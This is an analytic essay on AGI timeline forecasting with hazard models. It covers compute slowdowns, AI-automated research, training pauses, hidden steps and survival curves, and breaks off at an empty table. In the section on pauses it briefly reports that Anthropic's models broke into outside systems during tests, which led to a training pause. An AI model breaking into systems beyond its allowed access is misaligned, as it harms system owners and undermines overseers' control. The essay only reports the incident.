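Progress comes from better algorithms as well as more compute, since better algorithms get more out of the same chips. A compute clock accounts for these improvements only if they arrive in step with compute. If algorithms keep improving at their own pace, slower compute growth lowers the hazard much less than it would if algorithmic progress slowed too.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that slower compute growth would also slow algorithmic progress. They measure AI progress by METR's time horizon for software tasks. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute, and each improvement makes the next one harder to find. As a result, the growth rate of efficiency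 settles at a fixed multiple of that of experimental compute. If all compute grows half as fast, algorithmic efficiency and the time horizon eventually grow half as fast too.

Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of this model on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of models that each come in several sizes. Models within a family use the same algorithms and differ only in compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizons rose with compute in roughly straight lines, with similar slopes in both families. The lines flattened a little at the highest levels of compute, and the researchers don't consider the result decisive. They also tested only the link from compute to time horizons, and assumed the more contentious link from experimental compute to better algorithms.

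Whether algorithmic progress slows along with compute matters a lot for the 2030s. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. This adds 0.54 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year to the 0.60 from fourfold growth in compute, for a total of 1.15. Suppose the hazard is again 13.4% a year through 2030, but is now proportional to this total. If only compute slows, the total falls to 0.69 orders of magnitude a year and the hazard to 8.1%, which gives AGI a 71.9% chance of arriving by 2039. If algorithms slow in the same proportion, the hazard falls to 3.3% and the chance to 56.8%, as before.

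Recent evidence suggests progress doesn't depend so tightly on compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration since late 2025. If progress can speed up without faster growth in training compute, it may also hold up when that growth slows. But compute was still growing quickly during those months, so nobody has yet seen how a slowdown in compute growth affects algorithmic progress.

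Whitfill and colleagues also show that a slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones. The further away a milestone is, the more of the remaining progress has to happen after the slowdown. They used OpenAI's projections of its spending, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks with a 50% success rate then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, which takes longer to reach, the delay is seven years. These dates start from METR's original trend, which recent models have outpaced, but the reason distant milestones are delayed more still holds.

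A slowdown matters less to a forecaster who expects AGI to need only a little more compute. If one more tenfold increase is certain to be enough, fourfold annual growth produces AGI in 2028, before the slowdown begins. If AGI takes four tenfold increases, the first 2.4 arrive by the end of 2030, and the other 1.6 take until 2041 because growth is slower.

### A falling curve with a flat hazard

A 2025 forecast by a commenter on the forum LessWrong seems to show the drop Patel describes. The commenter gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, rising to 30% by about 2030 because developers' compute would grow another hundredfold by then. The commenter put another 50% on the period from 2030 to 2045, when compute would grow only a thousandfold over fifteen years, and the remaining 20% on later dates, partly because countries might agree to pause AI development.

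Read in points per year, this is a sharp decline. If "about 2030" means the end of that year, the three years from 2028 to 2030 get 6.7 points each and the next fifteen years get 3.3 each. But the hazard hardly changes:

| Period | Points | Points per year | Survival probability, start to end | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028–2030 | 20 | 6.7 | 90% to 70% | 8.4% |
| 2031–2045 | 50 | 3.3 | 70% to 20% | 8.4% |

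The points halve only because less probability remains and it is spread over more years. A constant hazard of 8.4% from the end of 2030 also puts the median at the end of 2034, which matches the commenter's "about 2034."

The result depends somewhat on the dates. If the 30% refers to the end of 2029, the hazard falls by nearly two-fifths, from 12.6% to 7.8%, which is a substantial drop but far from a collapse.

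If compute grows more slowly but the yearly hazard stays flat, each tenfold increase in compute must have a higher chance of producing AGI. In the commenter's forecast, the first tenfold increase has a 10% chance and the second has 22%, given that the first failed. The three between 2030 and 2045 have an average chance of 34% each. The commenter gives the later increases higher chances because they take longer, which leaves developers time for practical engineering that they skipped while compute was growing quickly. The forecast therefore depends on years of work as well as compute.

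In a later update, the same commenter expected the yearly chance to be highest between 2027 and 2032 and clearly lower after that. This brought the forecast closer to Patel's view, though the commenter did not say whether the lower chances were hazards or points.

Patel's wording is ambiguous in the same way. He softened "this decade or bust" to a "lower marginal probability per year", which could mean a falling hazard or just fewer percentage points of probability each year. His bets don't settle which he meant. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a human in any white-collar work. If the hazard of that milestone drops by three-quarters at the end of 2030, a median at the end of 2032 implies a 47% chance of reaching it by the end of 2030, compared with 40% if the hazard doesn't drop. Patel described himself as bearish about the next few years and bullish about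 the next few decades, which fits a flat or rising hazard better than a sharply falling one.

### When AI does the research

Any forecast that ties the hazard to compute has to assume something about who does the research. Whitfill and colleagues rule out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips. A commenter on Patel's post, who had worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, objected that once AI can write code better than any human, algorithms will improve so fast that advances that seem due in 2032 will arrive in the same year as that milestone. The commenter's median date for such an acceleration was 2028.

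Kwa uses a model to argue that the slowdown may not matter even without an explosion. The model's main variable is the share of AI research that AI can do, which rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Human researchers concentrate on the remaining tasks, so their effort per task doubles when AI can do half the work and rises a hundredfold when it can do 99%. More research produces better algorithms, which raise effective compute and let AI take over more of the work. Kwa estimated that AI could do between a quarter and a half of the work at the start of 2026.

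He made several choices that delay the result. In his model, AI never takes over all of the research, and fast progress on one task can't make up for slow progress on another. After 2029, the human workforce grows by 10% a year instead of 100%, just as compute growth slows. Even so, the median date for AI being able to do 99% of AI research is in 2032, and most of the model's runs get there by the early to mid-2030s. This milestone comes before AGI, because AI could do nearly all AI research and still be unable to do many other jobs. If AGI follows soon, the hazard of AGI rises in the years when compute growth is falling.

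The model is a weaker reply to Patel than its headline suggests, because it still depends heavily on growth in compute. Compute grows more than 900-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2035, and METR's note finds that this growth adds more to research output than the extra labour does. In Kwa's range of parameters, a hundredfold increase in labour multiplies research output by only about 1.6 to 5. The model therefore shows that automation can outweigh a gradual slowdown in compute growth, but not that it could make up for the loss if compute stopped growing.

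Kwa accepts that the date could be much later if growth in compute and human labour slows around 2030, nobody finds a better architecture, and developers run out of useful new ways to use their resources. Patel expects something close to that combination. The two forecasts differ less over chips than over whether AI will be doing most of the research by the time chips run short. Kwa wrote the model up in about 15 hours, chose its parameters by educated guess, and doesn't put much weight on the exact dates.

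### New methods may need little extra compute

A breakthrough might also come from an algorithm that existing chips could already run. The human brain learns with far less computation than today's largest training runs use. Davidson estimates that thirty years of human thought take about 10^24 operations, only three times as many as GPT-3's training. Training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, and the same computation now costs roughly $200,000. Many research groups can therefore afford experiments that use as much computation as thirty years of human thought, and they will still be able to if the largest runs stop growing.

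On this view, the hazard depends on how much compute researchers have as well as how fast it grows. Davidson's percentage trials leave out the amount. At the other extreme, every operation could count equally, whether it took place in 1990 or 2030. With fourfold annual growth, three-quarters of all the computation ever performed would then fall in the latest year, and the hazard would keep rising after growth slowed. Neither extreme is convincing, because the first makes the hazard vanish when growth stops and the second would make all the decades before the present one almost irrelevant.

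A simple compromise is to split the hazard of AGI into a constant part from new ideas and a part from new compute. Suppose that ideas contribute 3 of the original 13.4 percentage points of yearly hazard. When compute growth slows at the end of 2030, the other 10.4 points shrink to 2.6, so the hazard falls to 5.6%, rather than to 3.3% as it would if all of it came from compute. The chance of AGI by 2039 is then 64.7% instead of 56.8%.

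Researchers may also need years to learn what new compute makes possible. Reasoning models arrived two years after GPT-4, although the basic recipe looked simple in hindsight. If the hazard lags compute growth by three years, it stays at 13.4% until the end of 2033, and AGI has a 68.1% chance of arriving by 2039. A forecaster who expects the hazard to drop in the same year that compute growth slows assumes that developers exploit new chips immediately.

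### Pauses as stretches of lower hazard

Developers or governments can also slow AI deliberately. In a hazard model, a pause is an era with a lower rate. If the normal hazard is h per year and a pause of D years cuts it to q × h, the pause removes (1 − q) × h × D from the cumulative hazard. Estimating q is the hard part, because a pause rarely stops everything that could lead to AGI.

In a recent example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced at the end of November 2026 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Amodei added that no safety incident had prompted the delay.

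If everyone had stopped all work on AI for six weeks, the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 in the first example would have fallen from 41.6% to 40.7%. The real effect was much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The same delay to AGI would lower the 2030 chance by about 0.05 percentage points.

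The delay is so short because Anthropic continued its research and development. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post also wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would use the same chips for the next stage of their training. Rival developers did not have to stop either. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had already paused some training for several weeks after its models broke into outside systems during tests in the summer. It was the second of the leading companies to disclose such a pause.

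A rule about how companies use new models could have more effect than a delay in training them. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Lifland estimates that if the company did this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would cause a delay of three and a half to five months. The delays are longer than the waiting periods because waiting slows the feedback from better AI to faster research, which keeps progress going in Kwa's model after compute growth slows.

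Only a long and widely observed pause would change the forecast for the 2030s much. The AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence, a more advanced milestone than AGI, until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Suppose an agreement cut the hazard of AGI to a tenth of its normal level from the start of 2028 to the end of 2039. In the example with a sudden slowdown in compute, the chance of AGI by the end of 2039 would fall from 56.8% to 18.5%. If the three lost years of fast growth then took place in the early 2040s, the chance by 2100 would fall only from 94.4% to 92.2%. The pause would therefore mostly shift the chance of AGI from before 2040 to later in the century.

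The hazard might be higher after a pause than before it. If factories kept making chips while training was on hold, developers could use the whole stock as soon as the pause ended and achieve several tenfold increases in training compute within a year or two. An agreement that also limited chip production would prevent this.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible but thinks a slowdown of many years would probably require an agreement with China. The LessWrong commenter expects a lasting pause to become more likely if AGI has not arrived by some point between 2035 and 2045, as public attitudes change. A forecaster who agrees should lower the hazard for the middle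 of the century, even if chips and electricity are plentiful by then.

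## Why can the hazard rise or fall without a change of era?

The hazard of AGI can change even if the conditions of AI research stay the same. It rises if AGI requires several achievements, because researchers need time to complete the earlier ones. It falls if the forecaster is unsure of the true rate, because each year without AGI makes the higher rates less likely. A bend in a hazard curve is therefore weak evidence of a new era.

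### Hidden steps

Suppose AGI requires two breakthroughs, and researchers can't start on the second until they have made the first. Each has a constant hazard λ once work on it begins, and the forecaster can't tell whether the first has already happened.

After t years, the chance that researchers have made neither breakthrough is e^(−λt). To find the chance that they have made exactly one, suppose it came at time s. The probability of that is λe^(−λs) per year, and the chance that the second has still not come by time t is e^(−λ(t − s)). The product is λe^(−λt) for every s, so adding it up from 0 to t gives λt × e^(−λt). The survival probability is the sum of the two chances:

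S(t) = (1 + λt)e^(−λt)

AGI can arrive in the next short interval only if researchers have already made one breakthrough. The hazard is therefore λ times the probability that they have, given that AGI has not arrived:

h(t) = λ × λt/(1 + λt)

With three breakthroughs, the same reasoning gives

h(t) = λ × ½(λt)²/(1 + λt + ½(λt)²)

Both hazards start at zero and rise towards λ. In the table, λ is 5% a year and time is counted from the start of the research, so 70 years is the end of 2026 and 144 years is the end of 2100.

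| Years of effort | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 5% | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 5% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 70 | 5% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| 144 | 5% | 4.4% | 3.8% |

A forecaster who could see the steps would assign a hazard that jumps. With two steps, the hazard would be zero until the first breakthrough and 5% afterwards. The smooth curve averages over the possible dates of that jump.

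Knowing which steps researchers have completed changes near-term forecasts the most. In the two-step model, at the end of 2026 there is a 78% chance that the first breakthrough has happened and a 40.3% chance of AGI by the end of 2039. Learning that the breakthrough has happened would raise the 2039 forecast to 47.8%, and learning that it has not would lower the forecast to 13.9%. The corresponding forecasts for 2100 are 97.5% and 88.4%.

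### Steps of unknown difficulty

In practice, nobody knows λ. Davidson extends his framework to several tasks by giving each its own first-trial probability and lowering each estimate as failures accumulate. In his "conjunctive" version, AGI arrives once researchers have completed all the tasks, in any order. He assumes that the tasks are independent, so the chance of finishing all of them by a given year is the product of the chances of finishing each one by then.

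The hazard in this model starts near zero, rises for decades and then slowly declines. It rises because researchers are unlikely to finish every task early, and it declines because a long wait suggests that at least one task is very hard.

To compare models with different numbers of tasks, Davidson holds the chance of AGI in the first 100 years at 25%, the figure given by his central first-trial probability of 1/300 for a single task. Each task must therefore be easier when there are more of them, with a first-trial probability of 1/100 for two tasks, 1/30 for five and 1/17 for ten.

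For two tasks and one virtual success, the hazard after n years of failure is close to

2n/[(n + 99)(2n + 99)]

The hazard averages 0.01% in the first year, compared with 0.33% for a single task, and overtakes the single-task hazard after about 33 years. It peaks at 0.35% after 70 years, which happens to be the end of 2026, and declines to 0.31% by the end of 2100. Under this hazard, AGI has a 4.4% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 21.7% chance by 2100, compared with 3.4% and 16.7% for a single task.

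Davidson also simulated a sequential version, in which researchers must finish each step before starting the next. The hazard follows the same pattern but stays low for longer. With ten steps, it takes about 50 years to overtake the hazard in the simple model. After that, the yearly chances of AGI in the two models are within a factor of about two of each other. The conjunctive model comes that close to the simple model after about 35 years.

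The agreement depends on holding the 100-year chance fixed. Someone who thinks that several steps make AGI harder overall, and has not already allowed for this in the first-trial probability, should lower that chance. The agreement also depends on not knowing how many steps remain. Davidson calculates the chances for a forecaster who does know, using Laplace's first-trial probability of 1/2 for each step and 64 years of failure. If one step remains, AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 61% chance by 2120. If three remain, the chances are 0.8% and 22%.

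These low figures come from the assumption that the tasks are independent. Under this assumption, completing 997 of 1,000 tasks is no evidence that the last three are easy. Davidson calls the assumption fairly unrealistic. It is especially doubtful if a single advance, such as a better training method, can solve several tasks at once.

A hazard can rise and then fall even if every rate is constant and the forecaster knows them all. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) describes a machine with two components that runs as long as either one works. One component fails at 10% a year and the other at 5%. The machine's hazard starts at zero, passes 5% after 14 years, peaks at 5.5% after about 29 years and then falls back towards 5%.

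The same mathematics applies to AGI if it requires two achievements that researchers can make in either order. The hazard of AGI can exceed that of the slower achievement because sometimes only the faster one is still missing. As time passes without AGI, the missing achievement is increasingly likely to be the slower one, so the hazard falls.

### Mixed beliefs

Uncertainty about a single rate has a larger effect. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 thinks the hazard of AGI is constant and equally likely to be 10% or 0.5% a year. The predictive hazard is the average, 5.25%. The chance of twenty years passing without AGI is 13.5% under the higher rate and 90.5% under the lower one. If that happens, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 13%, and the predictive hazard falls to 1.7%, although neither rate has changed.

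| End of year | Probability that the rate is 10% | Predictive hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50% | 5.25% |
| 2036 | 28% | 3.1% |
| 2046 | 13% | 1.7% |
| 2066 | 2% | 0.7% |
| 2100 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The forecaster gives AGI a 39.5% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 65.4% chance by 2100. Averaging the two rates once and keeping the hazard at 5.25% would have given 49.5% and 97.9%. The error is much larger for 2100 because the forecaster has had longer to learn which rate applies.

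Under any mixture of constant rates, the predictive hazard falls at a speed equal to the variance of the rates under the forecaster's current beliefs. In the example, this variance starts at 0.0475², so the hazard falls by about 0.23 percentage points in the first year. It stops falling only when the forecaster is certain of the rate. The hazard under Laplace's rule falls for the same reason, with a range of possible rates instead of two.

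Uncertainty about a constant rate can lower the predictive hazard over time but never raise it, because the hazard falls at a speed equal to the variance of the forecaster's beliefs about the rate, and a variance can't be negative. A rising hazard needs another explanation, such as hidden steps, growing research effort or an upward jump.

Vaupel and Yashin pointed out that a population's hazard can fall even if no individual's hazard changes. For example, the share of released prisoners who reoffend each month falls with time since release. The same decline would appear if each person's hazard were constant but some had higher hazards than others, because the people at highest risk would reoffend early and leave a lower-risk group behind. The group's observed hazard would therefore approach that of its lowest-risk members. The same formulas apply to AGI, with possible hazard rates in place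 of groups of people.

Mixing groups with different hazards can produce what looks like a break between eras. In one of Vaupel and Yashin's examples, the hazard grows exponentially at 20% a year for half the population and at 10% for the other half. The average hazard climbs to about 6% near year 40, drops to 1.3% by year 48 because nearly everyone in the high-risk half has died, and then rises again.

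A forecaster's hazard for AGI could drop in the same way. Suppose they think that either current methods will produce AGI by the early 2030s or it will take many decades. If the early 2030s pass without AGI, the first hypothesis becomes very unlikely and the predictive hazard falls steeply, even if computing power keeps growing just as fast. So a forecast can have a low hazard after 2032 whether or not it assumes that compute growth slows.

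Researchers who study AI agents have run into the same ambiguity. Toby Ord first found that a constant hazard of failure per minute of human working time explained why agents succeed less often on longer tasks. He later concluded that the hazard declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the success curves can't establish this, because tasks of varying difficulty, each with a constant hazard, can produce the same curves. When Zhao simulated such tasks and fitted a standard survival curve, the fitted hazard fell steeply even though the hazard within each task was constant. Zhao's remedy is to run an agent several times on the same task, but AGI forecasters can't do the equivalent because they have only one history of AI research to observe.

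### A share for "never"

One of the mixed beliefs can be that AGI will never arrive. If this has probability π, and S₁(t) is the survival probability on the assumption that AGI arrives eventually, then

S(t) = π + (1 − π)S₁(t)

As S₁ falls to zero, S levels off at π. Medical statisticians call this a cure model, because it can describe a disease that some patients will never die from. Rutherford, Lambert and colleagues explain it in *Flexible Methods for Survival Analysis* (2020), a guide for NICE, the body that advises the English health service on which treatments to fund.

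Suppose the hazard is a constant 3% a year if AGI is going to arrive, and there is a 10% chance that it never will. The predictive hazard at the end of 2026 is then 2.7%. AGI has a 29.1% chance of arriving by 2039 and an 80.2% chance by 2100, compared with 32.3% and 89.1% if it were certain to arrive eventually. If AGI still hasn't arrived at the end of 2100, the probability that it never will has risen from 10% to 51%, so the predictive hazard has fallen to 1.5%.

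Davidson starts with a 10% probability that AGI is impossible in his central and high-end estimates, and 20% in his low-end one. He updates this probability as failures accumulate, and illustrates why with a red button. Suppose the button either has a 50% chance of making a sound on each press or never makes one, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely. Someone who never updates gives every press a 25% chance of a sound, so they give three silent presses a 42% chance (0.75³). This contradicts their own starting assumptions, because a 50% chance that the button never makes a sound means three silent presses must be at least 50% likely.

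Because of this update, a more optimistic first-trial probability can lower the forecast. With a 20% initial probability that AGI is impossible, increasing the first-trial probability from 1/300 to 1/50 raises Davidson's forecast for 2036 from 3.2% to 7.9%. Increasing it further to 1/10 lowers the forecast to 5.9%, because the failures so far then make it probable that AGI is impossible. A late start date mostly prevents this, because few failures are then counted.

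Even a small probability of "never" can make a rising hazard eventually fall. In another of Vaupel and Yashin's examples, 95% of a population has a hazard that rises by 0.2 percentage points every year, and the other 5% is immune. The observed hazard peaks at 6.4% after about 44 years and is below 1% by year 75. They suggest that divorce rates may rise and fall for this reason, without any "seven-year itch" in individual marriages. A forecaster who expects growing research effort to raise the hazard of AGI throughout the century, but assigns a 5% chance to "never", could get a similar curve.

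Forecasts for this century can't distinguish "never" from "extremely slowly". If the 10% share had a hazard of 0.01% a year instead of zero, the chance of AGI by 2100 would rise by less than 0.1 percentage points. Rutherford and colleagues warn of the same difficulty in small trials, where a low but real death rate can look like a cure.

A model can also include something close to a "never" share without having an explicit one. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and half a virtual success, Davidson's rule gives a 12% chance that AGI takes more than 10,000 years of effort. If he counts trials by growth in total research and the number of researchers stops growing in 2100, the chance that AGI takes more than a million years is between 28% and 41%. Adding a separate 10% chance of "never" to such a model may count the same doubt twice.

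### The hazards of standard curves

Forecasters often choose a standard smooth curve for the time until AGI, or fit one to survey answers. Each family of curves restricts how the hazard can rise or fall over time.

| Curve | Hazard after t years | How the hazard moves |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | λ | Constant |
| Weibull | (k/s)(t/s)^(k − 1) | Rises if k is above 1, falls if k is below 1 |
| Gompertz | a × e^(bt) | Rises or falls by a fixed percentage each year |
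| Gamma, shape 2 | λ²t/(1 + λt) | Rises from zero towards λ |
| Log-logistic | (β/m)(t/m)^(β − 1)/[1 + (t/m)^β] | Falls if β is 1 or less, otherwise rises and then falls |
| Lognormal | No simple formula | Rises from zero to a peak, then falls |

In the Weibull curve, s sets the time scale and k sets the shape. With k = 2, the hazard is proportional to elapsed time. Zhao notes that a Weibull curve with k of 1 or less, or a log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less, is exactly a mixture of constant hazards. Either curve could therefore describe a forecaster who thinks the true rate never changes.

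The gamma curve with shape 2 is the two-step model from before. Any whole-number shape corresponds to that many equal steps in sequence, so a forecaster who picks shape 5 implicitly assumes something like five hidden steps. A shape below 1 gives a falling hazard and can't be interpreted as a number of steps.

A Gompertz curve with a falling hazard implicitly includes a chance that AGI never arrives. If the hazard starts at 3% a year and falls by about 5% of its value each year (b = −0.05), the cumulative hazard can't exceed 0.03/0.05, or 0.6, so that chance is 55%.

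The lognormal curve is a bell curve applied to the logarithm of the waiting time. Suppose its median is 24 years from the end of 2026 and the logarithm has a standard deviation of 1. The hazard is then 0.3% after one year, peaks at 3.5% after about 15 years and falls to 2.2% by the end of 2100. A forecaster might choose this curve because it looks reasonable on a chart, without noticing that it gives AGI almost no chance of arriving in the first few months.

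The hazard starts near zero because these curves start the clock today. Many of them begin with a hazard of exactly zero, which makes sense for the first year of AI research but not for its seventy-first. A Weibull curve with k = 2 and a median at the end of 2050 gives an 18.4% chance of AGI by the end of 2039 if the clock starts at the end of 2026. If the clock starts at the end of 1956 and the median stays the same, the chance is 29.6%, because 70 years of effort have already raised the hazard.

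As with piecewise models, a good fit to past data doesn't show which curve to use. Rutherford and colleagues recommend choosing a curve for reasons that still hold after the data end, such as how the disease develops. For AGI, the equivalent reasons concern steps, uncertainty and research effort.

### When a smooth curve can replace a jump

A smooth hazard curve and a piecewise one give identical forecasts for 2039 and 2100 if their cumulative hazards match at those two dates. If the hazard rises linearly from 1% a year at the end of 2026 to 5% a year at the end of 2100, AGI has a 16.1% chance of arriving by the end of 2039 and an 89.1% chance by the end of 2100. A constant hazard of 1.35% a year until the end of 2039 and 3.35% a year afterwards gives the same two figures. The forecasts differ at other dates. By the end of 2050, for example, the smooth curve gives 32.7% and the piecewise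 one 42.0%.

How suddenly the hazard changes also matters little. Rutherford and colleagues point out that sudden changes in a hazard can look implausible, and the objection applies to AI as well, since developers take time to adopt a new method. But a hazard that rises evenly from 1% to 5% over four years gives the same survival probability at the end of those years as one that jumps from 1% to 5% halfway through, because both add up to the same total. Davidson expects that the chance of AGI rose gradually, but he approximates the rise with a jump when he suggests starting the count in 1966 if AGI had no real chance in the first ten years.

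A forecaster needs a jump to model a hazard that changes quickly at a known date and then settles at a new level, as could happen after a sudden change in research methods. Suppose the hazard rose fivefold within a year at the end of 2012, 56 years after research began. A Weibull curve can rise that fast at that point only if its shape parameter k is about 92, and its hazard would by now be more than 600 million times its 2012 level. With only two parameters, the curve can't rise steeply for one year and then level off. More flexible smooth curves can, but only if the forecaster specifies where they bend, which amounts to choosing a break date.

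A future jump is different because the forecaster doesn't know when it will come. Suppose that at the end of 2026 the hazard of AGI is 1% a year, and that it will rise to 5% when researchers find a better method, a discovery with a hazard of 10% a year. The predictive hazard rises smoothly, to 2.5% after five years and 3.7% after thirteen, so a smooth curve describes the forecast made in 2026 well. But if researchers find the method in 2031, the forecaster should move to 5% at once, and if the forecaster knows at the end of 2031 that nobody has found it, the estimate should return to 1%. The smooth curve would give 2.5% in both cases.

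## How far does the hazard's shape move probability between the 2030s and 2100?

Even if the chance of AGI by 2100 is fixed, changing the shape of the hazard can move most of that chance into or out of the 2030s. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2100, its chance of arriving by the end of 2039 is 56.4% when the hazard is five times higher before 2040 than afterwards, but only 6.4% when the hazard is five times higher from 2040 onwards.

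### The same 80% by 2100

If the chance of arrival by 2100 is 80%, the survival probability is 0.2, so the cumulative hazard over the 74 years from 2027 to 2100 is −ln 0.2, or 1.609. The hazard's shape determines how much of this total falls in the first 13 years. Suppose the hazard is h per year through the end of 2039 and h/5 per year afterwards.

1. The first 13 years add 13h to the cumulative hazard, and the next 61 add 61 × h/5, or 12.2h.
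2. The sum, 25.2h, must equal 1.609, so the hazard is 6.39% a year before the break and 1.28% after it.
3. The first 13 years therefore add 13 × 0.0639, or 0.830.
4. The survival probability at the end of 2039 is e^(−0.830), or 0.436, so AGI has a 56.4% chance of arriving by then.
5. The other 23.6 of the 80 points fall in 2040 to 2100.

The same steps give the other two rows of the table.

| Hazard after 2039 | Rate to 2039 | Rate from 2040 | Share of cumulative hazard before 2040 | Points in 2027–2039 | Points in 2040–2100 | Median |
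|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises fivefold | 0.51% | 2.53% | 4% | 6.4 | 73.6 | 2064 |
| Stays constant | 2.17% | 2.17% | 18% | 24.6 | 55.4 | 2058 |
| Drops to a fifth | 6.39% | 1.28% | 52% | 56.4 | 23.6 | 2037 |

Compared with a constant hazard, the falling hazard adds 32 percentage points to the probability of arrival before 2040, while the rising hazard removes only 18. Under a constant hazard, those 13 years hold 18% of the cumulative hazard, so there is little to remove.

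Smaller jumps in the hazard also change the chance of AGI by 2039, which is 38.2% if the hazard halves after that year and 14.4% if it doubles. Very large drops add less and less because the chance can't exceed 80%. A tenfold drop gives 66.6% and a twentyfold drop gives 72.8%.

These forecasters disagree less about 2040 to 2100 than their probabilities for those years suggest. A forecaster who expects the hazard to drop gives AGI a 23.6% chance of arriving in that period, a third of the chance given by a forecaster who expects it to rise. Much of that gap exists because the first forecaster thinks AGI will probably have arrived before 2040. If both reach the end of 2039 without AGI and don't revise their hazard rates, the first should give it a 54% chance of arriving by 2100 and the second 79%.

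### A limit for every rising or falling hazard

The constant hazard is also a dividing line for hazards that change more smoothly. *Nonparametric Life Test Sampling Plans* (Barlow and Gupta, 1964) is about testing how long manufactured items last without assuming a particular curve. It uses the fact that S(t)^(1/t) never rises over time if the hazard never falls, and never falls if the hazard never rises. This is because S(t)^(1/t) equals e raised to minus the average hazard up to time t. If a hazard never falls, its average over the first 13 years can't be higher than its average over all 74.

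If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, the hazard averages 2.17% a year over the period. The chance of arrival by 2039 is then at most 24.6% if the hazard never falls, and at least 24.6% if it never rises. Anyone who forecasts 40% by 2039 and 80% by 2100 therefore implicitly assumes that the hazard will fall at some point.

In a Dwarkesh Podcast post, Patel calls AGI timelines "very lognormal" and predicts that the yearly probability of AGI will crater after 2030. Whether a lognormal curve behaves this way depends on its width. Take one that starts at the end of 2026 and reaches 80% by 2100. If the logarithm of the wait has a standard deviation of 1, AGI has only an 18.5% chance of arriving by the end of 2039, less than under a constant hazard, because the hazard keeps rising until about 2046. With a standard deviation of 2, the chance is 48.9%, and the hazard peaks within the first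 few months, then falls to 5.6% a year by the end of 2030 and 3.0% by the end of 2039. Only the wider curve resembles Patel's prediction, and even its hazard declines gradually.

### The same 30% by 2039

We can instead fix the near-term forecast at a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2039. That implies a cumulative hazard of −ln 0.7, or 0.357, which is 2.74% a year for 13 years. The chance by 2100 then depends on the hazard rate over the following 61 years.

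| Hazard after 2039 | Rate from 2040 | AGI by end of 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to zero | 0% | 30% | None |
| Drops to a fifth | 0.55% | 50% | 2101 |
| Stays constant | 2.74% | 87% | 2052 |
| Rises fivefold | 13.7% | 99.98% | 2042 |

The four forecasts have identical probabilities for each year before 2040. A forecaster who says only "30% by 2039" could put the probability of AGI by 2100 anywhere from 30% to nearly 100%. A near-term forecast therefore implies little about the rest of the century unless the forecaster also specifies how the hazard rate changes over time.

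Even the weak assumption that the hazard never falls is enough to turn a near-term probability of AGI into a minimum probability for 2100. *Escaping Cannibalization?* (2020), a paper on how to price goods for a buyer who wants only one of them, proves that if an event has at least a probability q of happening by time x, and its hazard never falls, then the hazard at x is at least −ln(1 − q)/x. If AGI has a 30% chance of arriving within 13 years, the hazard at year 13 is therefore at least 2.74% a year. The hazard must stay at least that high afterwards, so AGI has at least an 87% chance of arriving by 2100.

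A claim that the hazard never rises is less informative, because it allows anything from 30% to 87%. *An Investigation of the Burn-in and Related Problems* (Lawrence, 1964) addresses a similar problem in medicine, that of predicting what share of cancer patients will survive for five years when a trial has run for perhaps only one. Lawrence assumed that the death rate falls with time, then calculated upper and lower limits from the average survival time and one percentile. An AGI forecaster can supply the percentile but not the average, because the average wait depends heavily on the distant years that the forecaster is trying to estimate.

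Health agencies regularly have to choose between models that agree about the early years and disagree about the later ones. In *Extrapolation beyond the end of trials to estimate long term survival and cost effectiveness*, Latimer and Adler (2022) describe a NICE appraisal of pembrolizumab for cancers of the oesophagus and its junction with the stomach. The committee found four ways of modelling survival credible, and the estimated gain from the drug ranged from 0.50 to 1.07 quality-adjusted life years per patient, depending on the model. For another cancer treatment, the estimated share of patients cured varied by 35 percentage points between models.

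The early part of a curve can also be a misleading guide to the later part. In trials that compare immunotherapy with standard cancer treatment, the survival curves often overlap at first, and sometimes the standard treatment leads, according to *Assessment of Treatment Effects and Long-term Benefits in Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor Trials*, a 2021 review. The curves separate clearly only after several months. The later rate therefore needs a plausible mechanism, as the paper on *survextrap* argues. For AI, that could be a limit on chip production or the automation of research. Without a mechanism, a forecaster has little reason to prefer one row of the table to another.

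### Moving the break date

In the calculations so far, the hazard rate falls at the end of 2039. The next table uses other dates but keeps the 80% total probability and the drop to a fifth.

| Break at the end of | Rate before | Rate after | Points in 2027–2039 | Points in 2040–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
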